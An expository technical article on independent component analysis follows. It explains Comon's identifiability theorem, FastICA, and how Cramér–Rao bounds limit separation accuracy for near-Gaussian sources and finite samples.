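# How noise, near-Gaussian sources and finite samples limit independent component analysis

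## What the ICA guarantee says and what it assumes

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for separating data into the hidden, independent causes that together produced it. It treats every measurement as a weighted sum of the same hidden variables, and estimates both the weights and the variables from the measurements alone. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, date the field to the early 1980s. In 1985 Ans, Hérault and Jutten showed that such separation could work, but nobody had a good explanation of why until Pierre Comon gave one in the early 1990s. Researchers have since used ICA to remove eye blinks and muscle activity from brain recordings, and to look for common factors behind the cash flow of shops in one retail chain.

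The standard illustration, which Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, use to open their tutorial, has two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different blend of the two voices $s_1$ and $s_2$:

$$x_1 = a_{11}s_1 + a_{12}s_2, \qquad x_2 = a_{21}s_1 + a_{22}s_2.$$

If we knew the four weights, we could solve for the two voices with school algebra. When the weights are unknown too, the equations have infinitely many solutions. ICA narrows them down with a single statistical assumption, that the two voices are independent, so the value of one at a given moment carries no information about the other.

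The general model is $x = As$, where $s$ holds $m$ independent hidden variables, called sources, and $x$ holds $d$ measurements. Column $j$ of the mixing matrix $A$, called the direction of source $j$, is the pattern that this source adds across the measurements. The analyst sees only $n$ samples of $x$. In the basic version, $m = d$, $A$ is invertible and there is no noise.

No amount of data can determine the scale, sign or order of the sources, because $x$ does not change if we double a source and halve its column, flip the sign of both, or renumber the sources along with their columns. The usual convention gives every source variance 1, which fixes the scale but not the sign or order. These ambiguities rarely matter in practice, and "identifiable" in ICA always means identifiable apart from them.

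### Whitening, and the rotation it leaves

The covariance matrix of the data partly determines the mixing matrix $A$, because it equals $AA^{\top}$ when the sources are independent with variance 1. Hyvärinen and Oja use a mixing matrix with rows (2, 3) and (2, 1), which gives the two measurements variances of 13 and 5 and a covariance of 7. These three numbers constrain four unknown weights, so one degree of freedom remains undetermined.

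Whitening uses all the information in the covariance. The analyst subtracts the mean, rotates the data onto the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. The whitened data have identity covariance, and the remaining mixing matrix is orthogonal, meaning it is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. For $d$ measurements, this reduces the number of unknowns from $d^2$ to $d(d-1)/2$, which is one angle for two measurements and 4,950 angles for 100.

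Whether the data determine those angles depends on the shape of the distribution. For example, two independent standard Gaussian sources have a joint density proportional to $\exp(-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2)$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Any rotation of these sources therefore yields two independent standard Gaussians again. The distribution contains no information about the original axes, so collecting more samples does not help.

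Two uniform sources, by contrast, have a joint distribution with a visible orientation. With variance 1, each source runs from $-\sqrt3$ to $\sqrt3$, so together they fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives the coordinates $y_1 = (s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $y_2 = (s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$. These are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because $y_1$ reaches its maximum of $\sqrt6$ only when both sources equal $\sqrt3$, and then $y_2$ must be zero. Requiring independence therefore identifies the original axes, up to quarter turns and reflections that only reorder the sources or flip their signs.

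### The theorem

Comon (1994) showed in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* that this holds much more generally than for squares. Suppose $x = As$ with $m = d$ and $A$ invertible, and the sources are mutually independent, with none constant and at most one Gaussian. Then any invertible matrix that expresses $x$ as a mixture of independent sources has the same columns as $A$, apart from order, sign and scale.

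The result rests on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953. If two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable that has non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian or constant. Pavan and Miranda apply this to two sources. Let $y_1 = a_1s_1 + a_2s_2$ and $y_2 = b_1s_1 + b_2s_2$ be a candidate pair of recovered sources, independent of each other. If $s_1$ is not Gaussian, it cannot have non-zero weight in both, so $a_1b_1 = 0$. Independent outputs are also uncorrelated, which for sources of variance 1 means $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = 0$, and so $a_2b_2 = 0$ as well. Each output therefore contains exactly one source. This argument does not require $s_2$ to be non-Gaussian, so the guarantee allows one Gaussian source. If both sources are Gaussian, the first step, $a_1b_1 = 0$, no longer follows.

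When a data set has several Gaussian sources, the directions of the non-Gaussian sources remain identifiable, and only the Gaussian ones can rotate among themselves. Forré (2026) proves this column-by-column version of the result in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. The condition $m = d$ also matters, because the usual rule of at most one Gaussian source applies only when the sources do not outnumber the measurements, as Wang and Seigal (2024) point out in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*.

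### Putting a number on non-Gaussianity

"Gaussian or not" is a crude distinction, and most of what follows needs a finer one. Cumulants provide it. They are the coefficients $\kappa_r$ in the expansion of the logarithm of a variable's characteristic function,

$$\log \mathbb{E}\,e^{itX} = \sum_r \kappa_r \frac{(it)^r}{r!}.$$

The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the third is the skewness, $k_3 = \mathbb{E}[X^3]$, and the fourth is the excess kurtosis, $k_4 = \mathbb{E}[X^4] - 3$. A Gaussian's cumulant generating function is quadratic, so all its cumulants above the second are zero.

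| Distribution | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0 | −1.2 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, exponential tails) | 0 | 3 |
| Two values, equally likely | 0 | −2 |

All four are symmetric, which is why the column contains only zeros. Excess kurtosis cannot fall below −2 but has no upper limit. Forré considers a variable that equals $a$ or $-a$ with probability $p$ each and is otherwise zero; its excess kurtosis is $(1-6p)/(2p)$. A source that is active 2% of the time ($p = 0.01$) has an excess kurtosis of 47. At $p = 1/6$ the excess kurtosis is exactly zero, although a variable with three possible values is far from Gaussian. Comon's theorem covers such a source, but a method that relies on kurtosis alone cannot find it.

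Cumulants suit ICA because they add over independent variables, and because multiplying a variable by $w$ multiplies its fourth cumulant by $w^4$. A mixture of unit-variance sources, with weights whose squares sum to 1, therefore has excess kurtosis

$$k_4\Big(\sum_j w_j s_j\Big) = \sum_j w_j^4\, k_4(s_j).$$

The 45-degree mixture of two uniform sources has an excess kurtosis of −0.6, half that of either source. For an equal mixture of 100 uniform sources, it is −0.012. Mixing makes the data more Gaussian, so an algorithm can look for the sources in the directions where the data are least Gaussian.

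### How FastICA works

FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja developed, is the most widely used algorithm of this sort. It runs as follows.

1. Centre and whiten the data.
2. Pick a random unit vector $w$.
3. Replace $w$ by $\mathbb{E}[x\,g(w^{\top}x)] - \mathbb{E}[g'(w^{\top}x)]\,w$, using sample averages for the expectations, and rescale it to length 1. The function $g$ fixes the measure of non-Gaussianity: the cube corresponds to kurtosis, and tanh is a common alternative.
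4. Repeat step 3 until $w$ stops turning.
5. For the remaining sources, run more vectors and keep them perpendicular, either one after another or all at once.

FastICA converges quickly because each pass cubes the coefficients of $w$ along the true source directions. With exact expectations, one pass of step 3 turns each coefficient $z_j$ into $k_4(s_j)\,z_j^3$ before rescaling. If two sources have equal kurtosis and the starting coefficients are 0.8 and 0.6, the ratio of the smaller to the larger falls from 0.75 to 0.42, then 0.075, then 0.0004. When $k_4$ is close to zero, the useful part of the update nearly disappears, and with real data the sampling error in the averages dominates. FastICA still returns a full set of directions when that happens, even for purely Gaussian data.

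Kurtosis is also very sensitive to outliers, a weakness Hyvärinen and Oja stress. A single value of 10 among 1,000 samples from a standard Gaussian raises the sample excess kurtosis from about 0 to nearly 8. This sensitivity is the main argument for using tanh instead of the cube, since tanh grows much more slowly.

The search can also stop in the wrong place. Tichavský, Koldovský and Oja (2006), in *Performance Analysis of the FastICA Algorithm and Cramér–Rao Bounds*, found that the version of FastICA that estimates all directions at once got stuck in between 1 and 100 of every 10,000 runs, with a pair of estimates about halfway between two true sources. They largely fixed this by checking each pair of estimates for a better solution 45 degrees away. Errors from finite data remain even when the search works perfectly.

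### Measuring the error

In a simulation, where $A$ is known, the analyst can multiply the estimated unmixing matrix by $A$. The product is the gain matrix, and each of its rows shows what one estimated source really contains. After sorting and rescaling, a row might read

$$\hat s_1 = s_1 + 0.1\,s_2.$$

The interference from source 2 is the square of its coefficient, here 0.01, so one per cent of the variance of $s_2$ appears in the estimate of $s_1$. If the sources had unequal variances, one would also multiply by the ratio of their variances, as in the definition in *Independent Vector Analysis* (2013). In whitened coordinates the estimated direction is off by $\arctan 0.1$, or 5.7 degrees. Signal engineers quote the inverse ratio in decibels, so the signal-to-interference ratio here is $10\log_{10}(1/0.01) = 20$ decibels.

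Interference of one per cent from each other source is harmless when there are only two sources, but it adds up when there are many. With 100 other sources, the estimate contains as much of the others combined as of the source it is supposed to represent, so the ratio is 0 decibels and the angle is 45 degrees. These angles refer to whitened data; converted back to the original measurements, the same error can look larger or smaller depending on $A$.

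Some papers summarise the gain matrix in one number, traditionally the Amari index. *On asymptotics of ICA estimators and their performance indices* (2012) proposes the minimum distance index instead, which measures how far the gain matrix is from the identity after the best reordering, sign changes and rescaling. The Amari index can change when the estimated sources are rescaled, so it is comparable across papers only if they standardise in the same way. Both indices require the true $A$, which is unknown for real data.

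### From a yes or no to an error bar

Comon's theorem concerns the exact distribution of $x$, which an analyst would have only after infinitely many samples. Under that assumption, a source is either Gaussian or not, and its direction is either determined or not. A source that is 99% Gaussian by variance, with an independent Laplace variable making up the other 1%, is not Gaussian, so the theorem applies to it just as it applies to a pure Laplace source. Its excess kurtosis is 0.0003. In 10,000 samples from an exact Gaussian, the sample excess kurtosis typically differs from zero by about 0.05, more than a hundred times as much. Kurtosis measured in a sample of that size therefore can't reliably distinguish this source from a Gaussian, even though its direction is identifiable from the exact distribution.

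The ICA guarantee gives no error bar. *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport* (Jha, Besserve and Buchholz, 2026) derives one for a method that looks for the projection farthest from a Gaussian in Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For a smooth non-Gaussian source and a large number of samples $n$, the interference from each of the other sources averages $V/n$, where $V$ depends only on the shape of the source's distribution. $V$ is the random fluctuation in the slope of the search criterion, divided by the square of the criterion's curvature at the true direction. As the source approaches a Gaussian, the squared curvature shrinks faster than the fluctuation, so $V$ grows without limit.

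A source with $V = 10$ reaches one per cent interference at 1,000 samples, while one with $V = 10{,}000$ needs a million, even though both satisfy every condition of the theorem. At 1,000 samples the formula would give the second source an interference of 10, which is far outside the range where the formula holds. In practice, the estimated direction is close to arbitrary. The $1/n$ rate also appears in FastICA, which Tichavský and colleagues find improves by 10 decibels with ten times the data. The Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator, allows a similar calculation without choosing an algorithm.

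To get from the theorem to an error bar, then, the user has to supply several things:

- The distance of each source from a Gaussian, as a number. This is usually the hardest to come by, since the sources are what the analysis is meant to find.
- The sample size. Forré notes that dependence between successive samples need not move the solution but does affect how quickly the estimates approach it, so 10,000 strongly correlated samples may be worth far fewer.
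- The dimension. With $d$ sources of similar shape the total interference is about $(d-1)V/n$, so a sample that is ample for 2 sources can be useless for 200.
- The noise level. The basic model has no noise at all. Hyvärinen and Oja leave it out on the grounds that the noise-free problem is hard enough, but real measurements seldom oblige, and Gaussian noise makes every projection look more Gaussian.
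- The number of sources. If $m$ exceeds $d$, the mixing matrix has no inverse, and even a perfect estimate of $A$ does not give back the sources by matrix inversion.
- A reason to believe that the sources are independent. Uncorrelated outputs are no evidence, because whitening produces those from any data with an invertible covariance matrix. If independence fails, FastICA still returns the most non-Gaussian directions it can find, and these need not be the direction of anything that generated the data.

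## The smallest error that any method can reach

The constant $V$ in the interference formula $V/n$ is specific to one search criterion, and a better criterion has a smaller constant. The Cramér–Rao bound gives the lower limit on this constant, which depends only on the sources. If a small change in a parameter barely changes the probability of the data, no method can estimate that parameter well. Fisher information measures how sensitive the probability is to the parameter, and inverting the Fisher information matrix gives the bound. Koldovský and Tichavský (2004), in *Cramér-Rao Lower Bound for Independent Component Analysis*, derived the limit for ICA with as many sources as measurements and no noise.

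### Two sources at a time

We write the estimated sources as $\hat s = (I+E)s$. The entry $\varepsilon_{kl}$ of $E$ is the coefficient of source $l$ in the estimate of source $k$, so its mean square is the interference. Source $k$ has density $p_k$, score function $\psi_k = -p_k'/p_k$ (the negative slope of the log density) and Fisher information $J_k = \mathbb{E}[\psi_k(s_k)^2]$.

1. A candidate unmixing matrix $W = (I+E)A^{-1}$ gives one sample the log-likelihood $\log|\det W| + \sum_k \log p_k\big(s_k + \sum_l \varepsilon_{kl}s_l\big)$.
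2. At the true solution, $E = 0$, the slope of this expression with respect to $\varepsilon_{kl}$ is $-\psi_k(s_k)\,s_l$.
3. The variance of that slope is $\mathbb{E}[\psi_k^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s_l^2] = J_k$, because the sources are independent and have variance 1.
4. The slopes for $\varepsilon_{kl}$ and $\varepsilon_{lk}$ have covariance $\mathbb{E}[s_k\psi_k(s_k)]\,\mathbb{E}[s_l\psi_l(s_l)]$. Integration by parts shows that each factor equals 1.
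5. The slope for $\varepsilon_{kl}$ is uncorrelated with the slope for every other entry of $E$, because each of those covariances has the mean of a source or the mean of a score as a factor, and both means are zero.

The big information matrix therefore falls apart into one small block per pair of sources, which is easy to invert:

$$n\begin{pmatrix} J_k & 1\\ 1 & J_l\end{pmatrix}^{\phantom{1}}\quad\text{with inverse}\quad \frac{1}{n\,(J_kJ_l-1)}\begin{pmatrix} J_l & -1\\ -1 & J_k\end{pmatrix}.$$

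The top left entry of the inverse is the bound for source $l$ in the estimate of source $k$:

$$\text{interference of } l \text{ in } k \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{J_l}{J_kJ_l-1}.$$

The mixing matrix has dropped out. Without noise, a nearly singular $A$ is no harder to undo than a well-behaved one.

The smallest achievable error depends on how far $J$ is above 1. $J$ is never below 1, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $1 = \mathbb{E}[s\psi(s)]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[s^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(s)^2] = J$. Equality requires $\psi(s)$ to be proportional to $s$, which happens only when $s$ is Gaussian.

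If both sources are Gaussian, which is Comon's exception, then $J_kJ_l - 1 = 0$, so the block is singular and the bound is infinite. A small rotation of the pair sets $\varepsilon_{kl} = -\varepsilon_{lk}$, and the information about its angle is $J_k + J_l - 2$ per sample, which is zero for two Gaussians.

The bound stays finite when only one source is Gaussian. A Laplace source has $J = 2$, so when the other source is Gaussian, at least $1/n$ of the Gaussian source leaks into the Laplace estimate and at least $2/n$ of the Laplace source leaks into the Gaussian estimate. The Gaussian source does not help to find the angle between them. Koldovský, Tichavský and Oja remark in *Efficient Variant of Algorithm FastICA for Independent Component Analysis* (2006) that a nearly Gaussian source can be estimated only thanks to the others.

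*Cramér-Rao Bounds for Complex-Valued Independent Component Extraction* (Kautský, Koldovský and colleagues, 2019) considers one non-Gaussian source among $d-1$ Gaussian ones. The full mixing matrix is then not identifiable, so no bound exists for it. If only the non-Gaussian source is wanted, the total interference still has a finite lower bound, $(d-1)/(n(J-1))$. This is the sum of the $d-1$ terms that the pairwise formula gives for that source, ignoring that the Gaussian sources cannot be separated from one another.

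The derivation assumed that the analyst knows the source densities, which is almost never true. For large samples, the limit is the same when the densities are unknown. Changing the assumed density of source $k$ changes the log-likelihood by a function of $s_k$ alone. This function is uncorrelated with $\psi_k(s_k)s_l$, so estimating the density loses no information about the direction. *Efficient independent component analysis* (2007) constructs an estimator for unknown densities that is asymptotically efficient, meaning that its variance approaches the limit as $n$ grows.

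Tichavský and colleagues gave the same bound in their 2006 analysis of FastICA, but their derivation contained mistakes. They later corrected the matrix form of the bound in *Corrections to "Performance Analysis of the FastICA Algorithm and Cramér–Rao Bounds"* and confirmed that the mistakes did not affect the interference terms.

### Close to the Gaussian

$J$ is an awkward number to obtain, because it requires the derivative of a density. For a source close to a Gaussian, skewness and excess kurtosis are enough. Start from the identity $J - 1 = \mathbb{E}[(\psi(s)-s)^2]$, which follows from $\mathbb{E}[s\psi(s)] = 1$. Then write the density as a standard Gaussian density multiplied by a small correction,

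$$1 + \frac{k_3}{6}(s^3-3s) + \frac{k_4}{24}(s^4-6s^2+3).$$

Taking the slope of the logarithm gives $\psi(s) \approx s - \frac{k_3}{2}(s^2-1) - \frac{k_4}{6}(s^3-3s)$. For a Gaussian variable, the two polynomials in this expression are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 2 and 6, so

$$J - 1 \approx \frac{k_3^2}{2} + \frac{k_4^2}{6}.$$

*Fisher information and the central limit theorem* (Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze, 2012) proves a rigorous version for a standardised sum of $N$ independent copies of one variable. If the variable has a finite fourth moment, the leading term of $J-1$ is half the squared skewness of the sum. If the skewness is zero and the sixth moment is finite, the leading term is one sixth of the squared excess kurtosis. Both results also require the sum to have finite Fisher information for large enough $N$. For a skewed source, the kurtosis term is of higher order in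 $1/N$ and other terms of similar size appear at that order, so the two-term formula is only a guide when both cumulants matter.

When both $J$s are close to 1, the bound simplifies to $1/n$ divided by $(J_k-1)+(J_l-1)$. For two symmetric sources with the same excess kurtosis, this gives

$$\text{interference per pair} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{3}{n\,k_4^2}.$$

Halving the kurtosis therefore quadruples the number of samples needed, and if $k_4$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, more data do not help. Two sources with equal skewness and little other non-Gaussianity have a limit of $1/(n\,k_3^2)$, a third of the limit for kurtosis of the same size.

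The source discussed earlier, whose variance is 99% Gaussian and 1% Laplace, has an excess kurtosis of 0.0003. Any method needs at least 3.3 billion samples to separate two such sources to one per cent interference.

The approximation fails quickly once the source is no longer close to Gaussian. The table compares it with the exact value for some familiar distributions. The generalised Gaussian has density proportional to $\exp(-|\lambda s|^{\alpha})$, where $\alpha$ is 2 for a Gaussian and 1 for a Laplace distribution.

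| Source | Excess kurtosis | $k_4^2/6$ | Exact $J-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t, 64 degrees of freedom | 0.1 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
| Generalised Gaussian, $\alpha = 1.6$ | 0.55 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Logistic | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.097 |
| Laplace | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 6 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 0.24 | infinite |

The approximation is least accurate for heavy-tailed sources, where it overstates the precision that any method can reach. For example, if a source follows a standard Gaussian except that one value in a thousand comes from a Gaussian ten times as wide, its excess kurtosis is about 24 and the approximation gives $J - 1 \approx 99$. The true value is below 0.1, so the approximation is too high by a factor of about a thousand. This happens because rare large values raise the kurtosis but barely change the slope of the log density where almost all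 the samples fall.

The rule errs in the other direction for the uniform distribution, because the sharp edges of the density carry information that the fourth moment does not reflect. The three-valued source with zero kurtosis is a more extreme case, since its $k_3$ and $k_4$ are both zero. Small cumulants therefore justify the rule only if the density is also smooth and close to the Gaussian curve.

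### A million samples in 768 dimensions

Suppose an analyst has $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ independent, noise-free samples in $d = 768$ dimensions, generated by 768 symmetric, smooth sources, each with an excess kurtosis of 0.1. The limit per pair is $3/(10^6 \times 0.01) = 0.0003$, which corresponds to an angle of about one degree. The analyst would be satisfied with this error when looking at any two sources alone.

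Each estimate, though, receives interference from 767 other sources. Their combined power is about 0.23 times that of the source being estimated, a signal-to-interference ratio of 6.4 decibels, and the estimated direction is about 26 degrees from the true one in whitened coordinates. No unbiased method can do better, even if it is given the exact density of every source.

For Laplace sources the limit per pair is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 10^{-6}$, and the sum over the 767 other sources is about 0.0005, which corresponds to an angle of 1.3 degrees. Reducing the total interference to one per cent would take about 51,000 samples for the Laplace sources and about 23 million for the near-Gaussian ones. These figures assume that $d$ is small relative to $n$, and there are additional errors when it is not.

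For a kurtosis of 0.05, the formula gives a total of 0.92 at a million samples. Values this large are only a rough guide, because the bound covers only unbiased estimators. Koldovský and colleagues simulated 2,000 samples of 21 sources: one Gaussian, ten Laplace and ten generalised Gaussian. As the exponent of the last ten approached 2, the bound went to infinity, but the measured signal-to-interference ratio of the Gaussian source stayed higher than the bound allowed, which they attributed to bias. The total also cannot exceed 1, because the squared coefficients of a direction of length 1 in whitened space add up to 1, however badly the analyst chose it.

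### How close FastICA comes

FastICA's error also has a formula, which allows a direct comparison with the bound. Tichavský and colleagues worked it out for two versions. The one-unit version searches for each direction separately. The symmetric version updates all directions in parallel and makes them perpendicular again after every pass. For a function $g$ and a source $s_k$ of variance 1, define

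$$\mu_k = \mathbb{E}[s_k g(s_k)],\quad \rho_k = \mathbb{E}[g'(s_k)],\quad \gamma_k = \mathbb{E}[g(s_k)^2]-\mu_k^2,\quad \tau_k = |\mu_k-\rho_k|.$$

For large $n$, the interference of source $l$ in the estimate of source $k$ is $V_{kl}/n$, with

$$V_{kl}^{\text{one-unit}} = \frac{\gamma_k}{\tau_k^2},\qquad V_{kl}^{\text{symmetric}} = \frac{\gamma_k+\gamma_l+\tau_l^2}{(\tau_k+\tau_l)^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the fluctuation and $\tau$ the curvature, as in the earlier definition of $V$.

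Kurtosis-based FastICA uses $g(s) = s^3$, so $\mu = 3 + k_4$, $\rho = 3$ and $\tau = |k_4|$. For a nearly Gaussian source, the sixth moment is close to 15, which gives $\gamma \approx 15 - 9 = 6$. The interference is then about $6/(n\,k_4^2)$ for the one-unit version and $12/(4n\,k_4^2) = 3/(n\,k_4^2)$ for the symmetric version. Symmetric FastICA therefore reaches the Cramér–Rao bound when the sources are nearly Gaussian. The one-unit version needs twice the data for the same interference because it uses only the shape of the source it is estimating, while the symmetric version combines information from both sources in a pair.

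The comparison changes when the sources are not close to Gaussian. The table gives $n$ times the interference for two sources with the same distribution when $g$ is cubic.

| Sources | One-unit | Symmetric | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Gaussian, $k_4 = 0.1$ | about 600 | about 300 | about 300 |
| Laplace | 6 | 3.25 | 0.67 |
| Uniform | 0.43 | 0.46 | none |
| Two values, equally likely | 0 | 0.25 | none |

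For Laplace sources, symmetric FastICA with a cubic $g$ needs almost five times as many samples as the best possible method. For sources with two values, the error of the one-unit version falls faster than $1/n$, but the error of the symmetric version stays at $1/(4n)$ because of the perpendicularity constraint. In a finite sample, independent sources have a chance correlation of roughly $1/\sqrt n$. The symmetric version forces the sample correlation of the estimated sources to be exactly zero, which tilts each estimate by half the chance correlation, and the square of that tilt is $1/(4n)$. This floor is negligible for nearly Gaussian sources, where it contributes $0.25/n$ to the error and the rest contributes $300/n$.

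Software often extracts the directions one after another, keeping each perpendicular to those already found. The order matters because later directions must stay perpendicular to an earlier one even if it is wrong. According to *The squared symmetric FastICA estimator* (2015), a source found later receives interference of $(V_l + 1)/n$ from an earlier source $l$, where $V_l$ is the earlier source's one-unit constant. Suppose the data contain a Laplace source with $V = 6$ and a near-Gaussian one with $V = 600$. If the algorithm finds the Laplace source first, its estimate contains interference of $6/n$ from the near-Gaussian source. If it finds the near-Gaussian source first, the interference in the Laplace estimate is $601/n$.

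*Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis* (2014) compares these errors across two families of distributions and four methods, including JADE and FOBI, two other algorithms based on fourth moments. All four methods have high variances when the sources are close to normally distributed. Symmetric FastICA and JADE perform best, with similar results, and FOBI performs badly when the sources have similar kurtosis. Switching to another fourth-moment method is therefore unlikely to make a decomposition reliable if its sources are nearly Gaussian.

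*A convergence and asymptotic analysis of the generalized symmetric FastICA algorithm* (2014) shows that the 2006 formulas hold only for symmetric sources, because their derivation neglected the effect of subtracting the sample mean. With asymmetric sources, this centring removes the average of $g$ from the fluctuation. For a skewed near-Gaussian source and $g(s) = s^2$, $\gamma$ is then about 2 rather than 3, and symmetric FastICA reaches the limit of $1/(n\,k_3^2)$. The corrected analysis agrees with simulations and confirms that a suitable version of FastICA can still attain the bound.

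### Simulations and false solutions

In their main test, Tichavský and colleagues mixed four generalised Gaussian sources of 5,000 samples each, 100 times for every exponent, and separated them with eight variants of FastICA. The measured errors matched the formulas well, except when the cubic $g$ was used with heavy-tailed sources, where the results were erratic. The variance for the cubic $g$ involves the sixth moment, and sample averages of sixth powers converge very slowly when the tails are heavy.

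They also tested two slower algorithms, RADICAL and NPICA, whose developers had presented them as more accurate. With 1,000 samples, symmetric FastICA seemed to beat both when the sources were nearly Gaussian. This fits the calculation above, in which symmetric FastICA has almost no room to improve for such sources.

The formulas and the bound describe small errors around the right solution and assume that the search has reached it, so they don't cover runs that end at a wrong one. In the rare runs that get stuck halfway between two sources, each estimate contains equal parts of both, and the interference is 1 regardless of $n$. Tichavský and colleagues measured how often this happened with two to five uniform sources, counting any run in which a source ended up below 3 decibels. Their check of each pair eliminated the failures at every sample size except the smallest, 200, where it reduced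 them sharply.

A well-chosen $g$ does not rule out false solutions either. Forré gives an example with two identical sources whose density has three narrow peaks, at −1.5, 0 and 1.5. A gradient method that uses the exact score function still has a stable resting point where each output is an equal mixture of the two sources, and a run that starts nearby will stay there. Using several random starts reduces this risk and takes little extra computation.

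### Sources without a bound

The bound requires $J$ to be finite, but it is infinite for some common distributions, the simplest being the uniform. The Cramér–Rao argument assumes that the range of possible data does not depend on the parameters. Mixtures of two uniform sources fill a parallelogram whose edges depend on the mixing matrix, so a single sample outside the parallelogram for a candidate matrix rules that matrix out. The mean squared error can therefore fall faster than the usual $1/n$ rate.

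Tichavský and colleagues show the consequence using FastICA. If $g$ is a high power of $s$, it gives almost all the weight to samples near the edges. For uniform sources, the constant $V$ goes to zero as the power increases, so no lower limit on the error of the form $c/n$ with $c > 0$ can hold. The same applies to a sine wave sampled at random times and to a source with two values.

Some peaked distributions also have no bound, including the generalised Gaussians with an exponent $\alpha$ of ½ or less. Their $J$ is infinite because of the spike at zero, where $\psi(s)^2$ grows like $|s|^{2\alpha-2}$, and the integral of that diverges when $\alpha \le 1/2$. Tichavský and colleagues describe these distributions as long-tailed, but the tails don't make $J$ infinite. Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom has heavier tails than any of them, and its $J$ is only 1.25.

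Algorithms have trouble exploiting such a spike. Koldovský and colleagues use $g(s) = s\,e^{-\eta|s|}$, which concentrates on smaller values as $\eta$ grows. They prove that for exponents below ½, the one-unit error constant goes to zero as $\eta$ increases. In practice, a large $\eta$ often kept the algorithm from converging to the right solution, so they fixed $\eta$ at 3.348.

An infinite $J$ also requires perfectly sharp edges or spikes. Koldovský and colleagues tested two-valued sources with a slight Gaussian blur of standard deviation $\varepsilon$. For these sources $J$ is finite, roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. With ten such sources and 1,000 samples, the perpendicularity floor alone holds symmetric FastICA at about 26 decibels however small the blur is, while the limit for any method keeps improving as the blur shrinks.

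### Choosing the contrast function

FastICA looks for directions where the average of some function $G$ is as large or as small as possible. $G$ is called the contrast function, and $g$ is its derivative. The best $g$ for a source is its score function $\psi$. With that choice, $\mu = 1$, $\rho = J$ and $\gamma = \tau = J - 1$, so for equal sources the error constants are

$$V^{\text{one-unit}} = \frac{1}{J-1},\qquad V^{\text{symmetric}} = \frac{1}{2(J-1)}+\frac14.$$

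The symmetric version comes close to the bound when $J$ is near 1, and the one-unit version comes close when $J$ is large. At $J = 2$, the constant is 0.75 for the symmetric version and 1 for the one-unit version, compared with a bound of 0.67.

Multiplying $g$ by a constant or adding a multiple of $s$ to it leaves $\gamma/\tau^2$ unchanged. This explains why kurtosis does so well when sources are near-Gaussian. The score of a symmetric near-Gaussian source is a multiple of $s$ plus a small multiple of $s^3$, which for FastICA is equivalent to $s^3$ alone. For a skewed near-Gaussian source, the equivalent choice is $s^2$.

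The cubic is a poor choice for sources with heavier tails. Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom has a bound of $2.2/n$ per pair, but its sixth moment is infinite, so the cubic's error constant is infinite too. The score of a Laplace source is proportional to the sign of $s$, which jumps at zero, and Tichavský and colleagues found that FastICA does not converge with such discontinuous functions. Tanh is a smooth substitute that lowers the symmetric constant for Laplace sources from 3.25 with the cubic to about 1.3. In simulations by Tichavský and colleagues, the cubic was the best fixed choice for sources with lighter tails than a Gaussian, and $g(s) = s\,e^{-s^2/2}$ was the best for those with heavier tails.

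With a bad choice of nonlinearity, a method can also fail to find a source, because $V$ is infinite wherever $\tau = 0$. For the cubic nonlinearity this happens at zero kurtosis, as with the three-valued source at $p = 1/6$. Symmetric FastICA with tanh separates two such sources with an error of only $1/(4n)$.

In gradient-based ICA, the wrong function can drive the algorithm away from the correct answer. Textbooks usually recommend one function based on tanh for sources with positive excess kurtosis and another for those with negative excess kurtosis. Forré shows that this rule works for the standard distributions but not in general. One counterexample is a source that takes the values ±100 five times in a million and ±1 otherwise. Its excess kurtosis is about 451, so the rule selects the function for positive excess kurtosis, which makes the correct solution unstable. FastICA users don't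 have to choose a sign in this way, because the algorithm's error depends on the size of $\mu - \rho$ but not on its sign. They still have to choose the shape of $g$.

One solution is to estimate the score from the data. EFICA, the algorithm of Koldovský and colleagues, first runs symmetric FastICA with tanh. It then uses each recovered source's fourth moment to choose a suitable $g$ for that source, and refines each direction without requiring the directions to be exactly perpendicular. If the chosen functions are the true scores, EFICA attains the Cramér–Rao bound for large samples. It takes about three times as long as ordinary FastICA. On artificial mixtures of ten speech recordings with 5,000 samples each, it raised the median signal-to-interference ratio from 25.0 to 27.8 decibels, and the mean from 27.4 to 35.9. NPICA, which estimates the densities without assuming a family of distributions,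 reached a higher median of 30.4 decibels but needed much more computation.

In *FastICA with Learned Scores from the Empirical Characteristic Function*, Watts and Manton (2026) learn $g$ before separating the sources. They project the whitened data onto about a dozen random directions, estimate a score function for each projection from its characteristic function, and average the estimates into one table that FastICA uses at every step. They ran 100 tests for each of two source distributions, using eight sources and 1,000 samples each time. On generalised Gaussian sources with an exponent of 1.6, the method performed about as well as the usual fixed functions. On skewed, discrete Poisson sources, tanh performed worse, a function sensitive to skewness did best, and the learned function remained competitive. The method took about as long to run as ordinary FastICA.

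A discrete source has no density and therefore no Cramér–Rao bound, although Watts and Manton describe the skewness-sensitive function as nearly reaching that bound on the Poisson sources. The generalised Gaussian sources do have a bound, about 0.0094 per pair, or 0.07 in total from the seven other sources. That is large enough that no choice of $g$ would have separated the generalised Gaussian sources cleanly with 1,000 samples.

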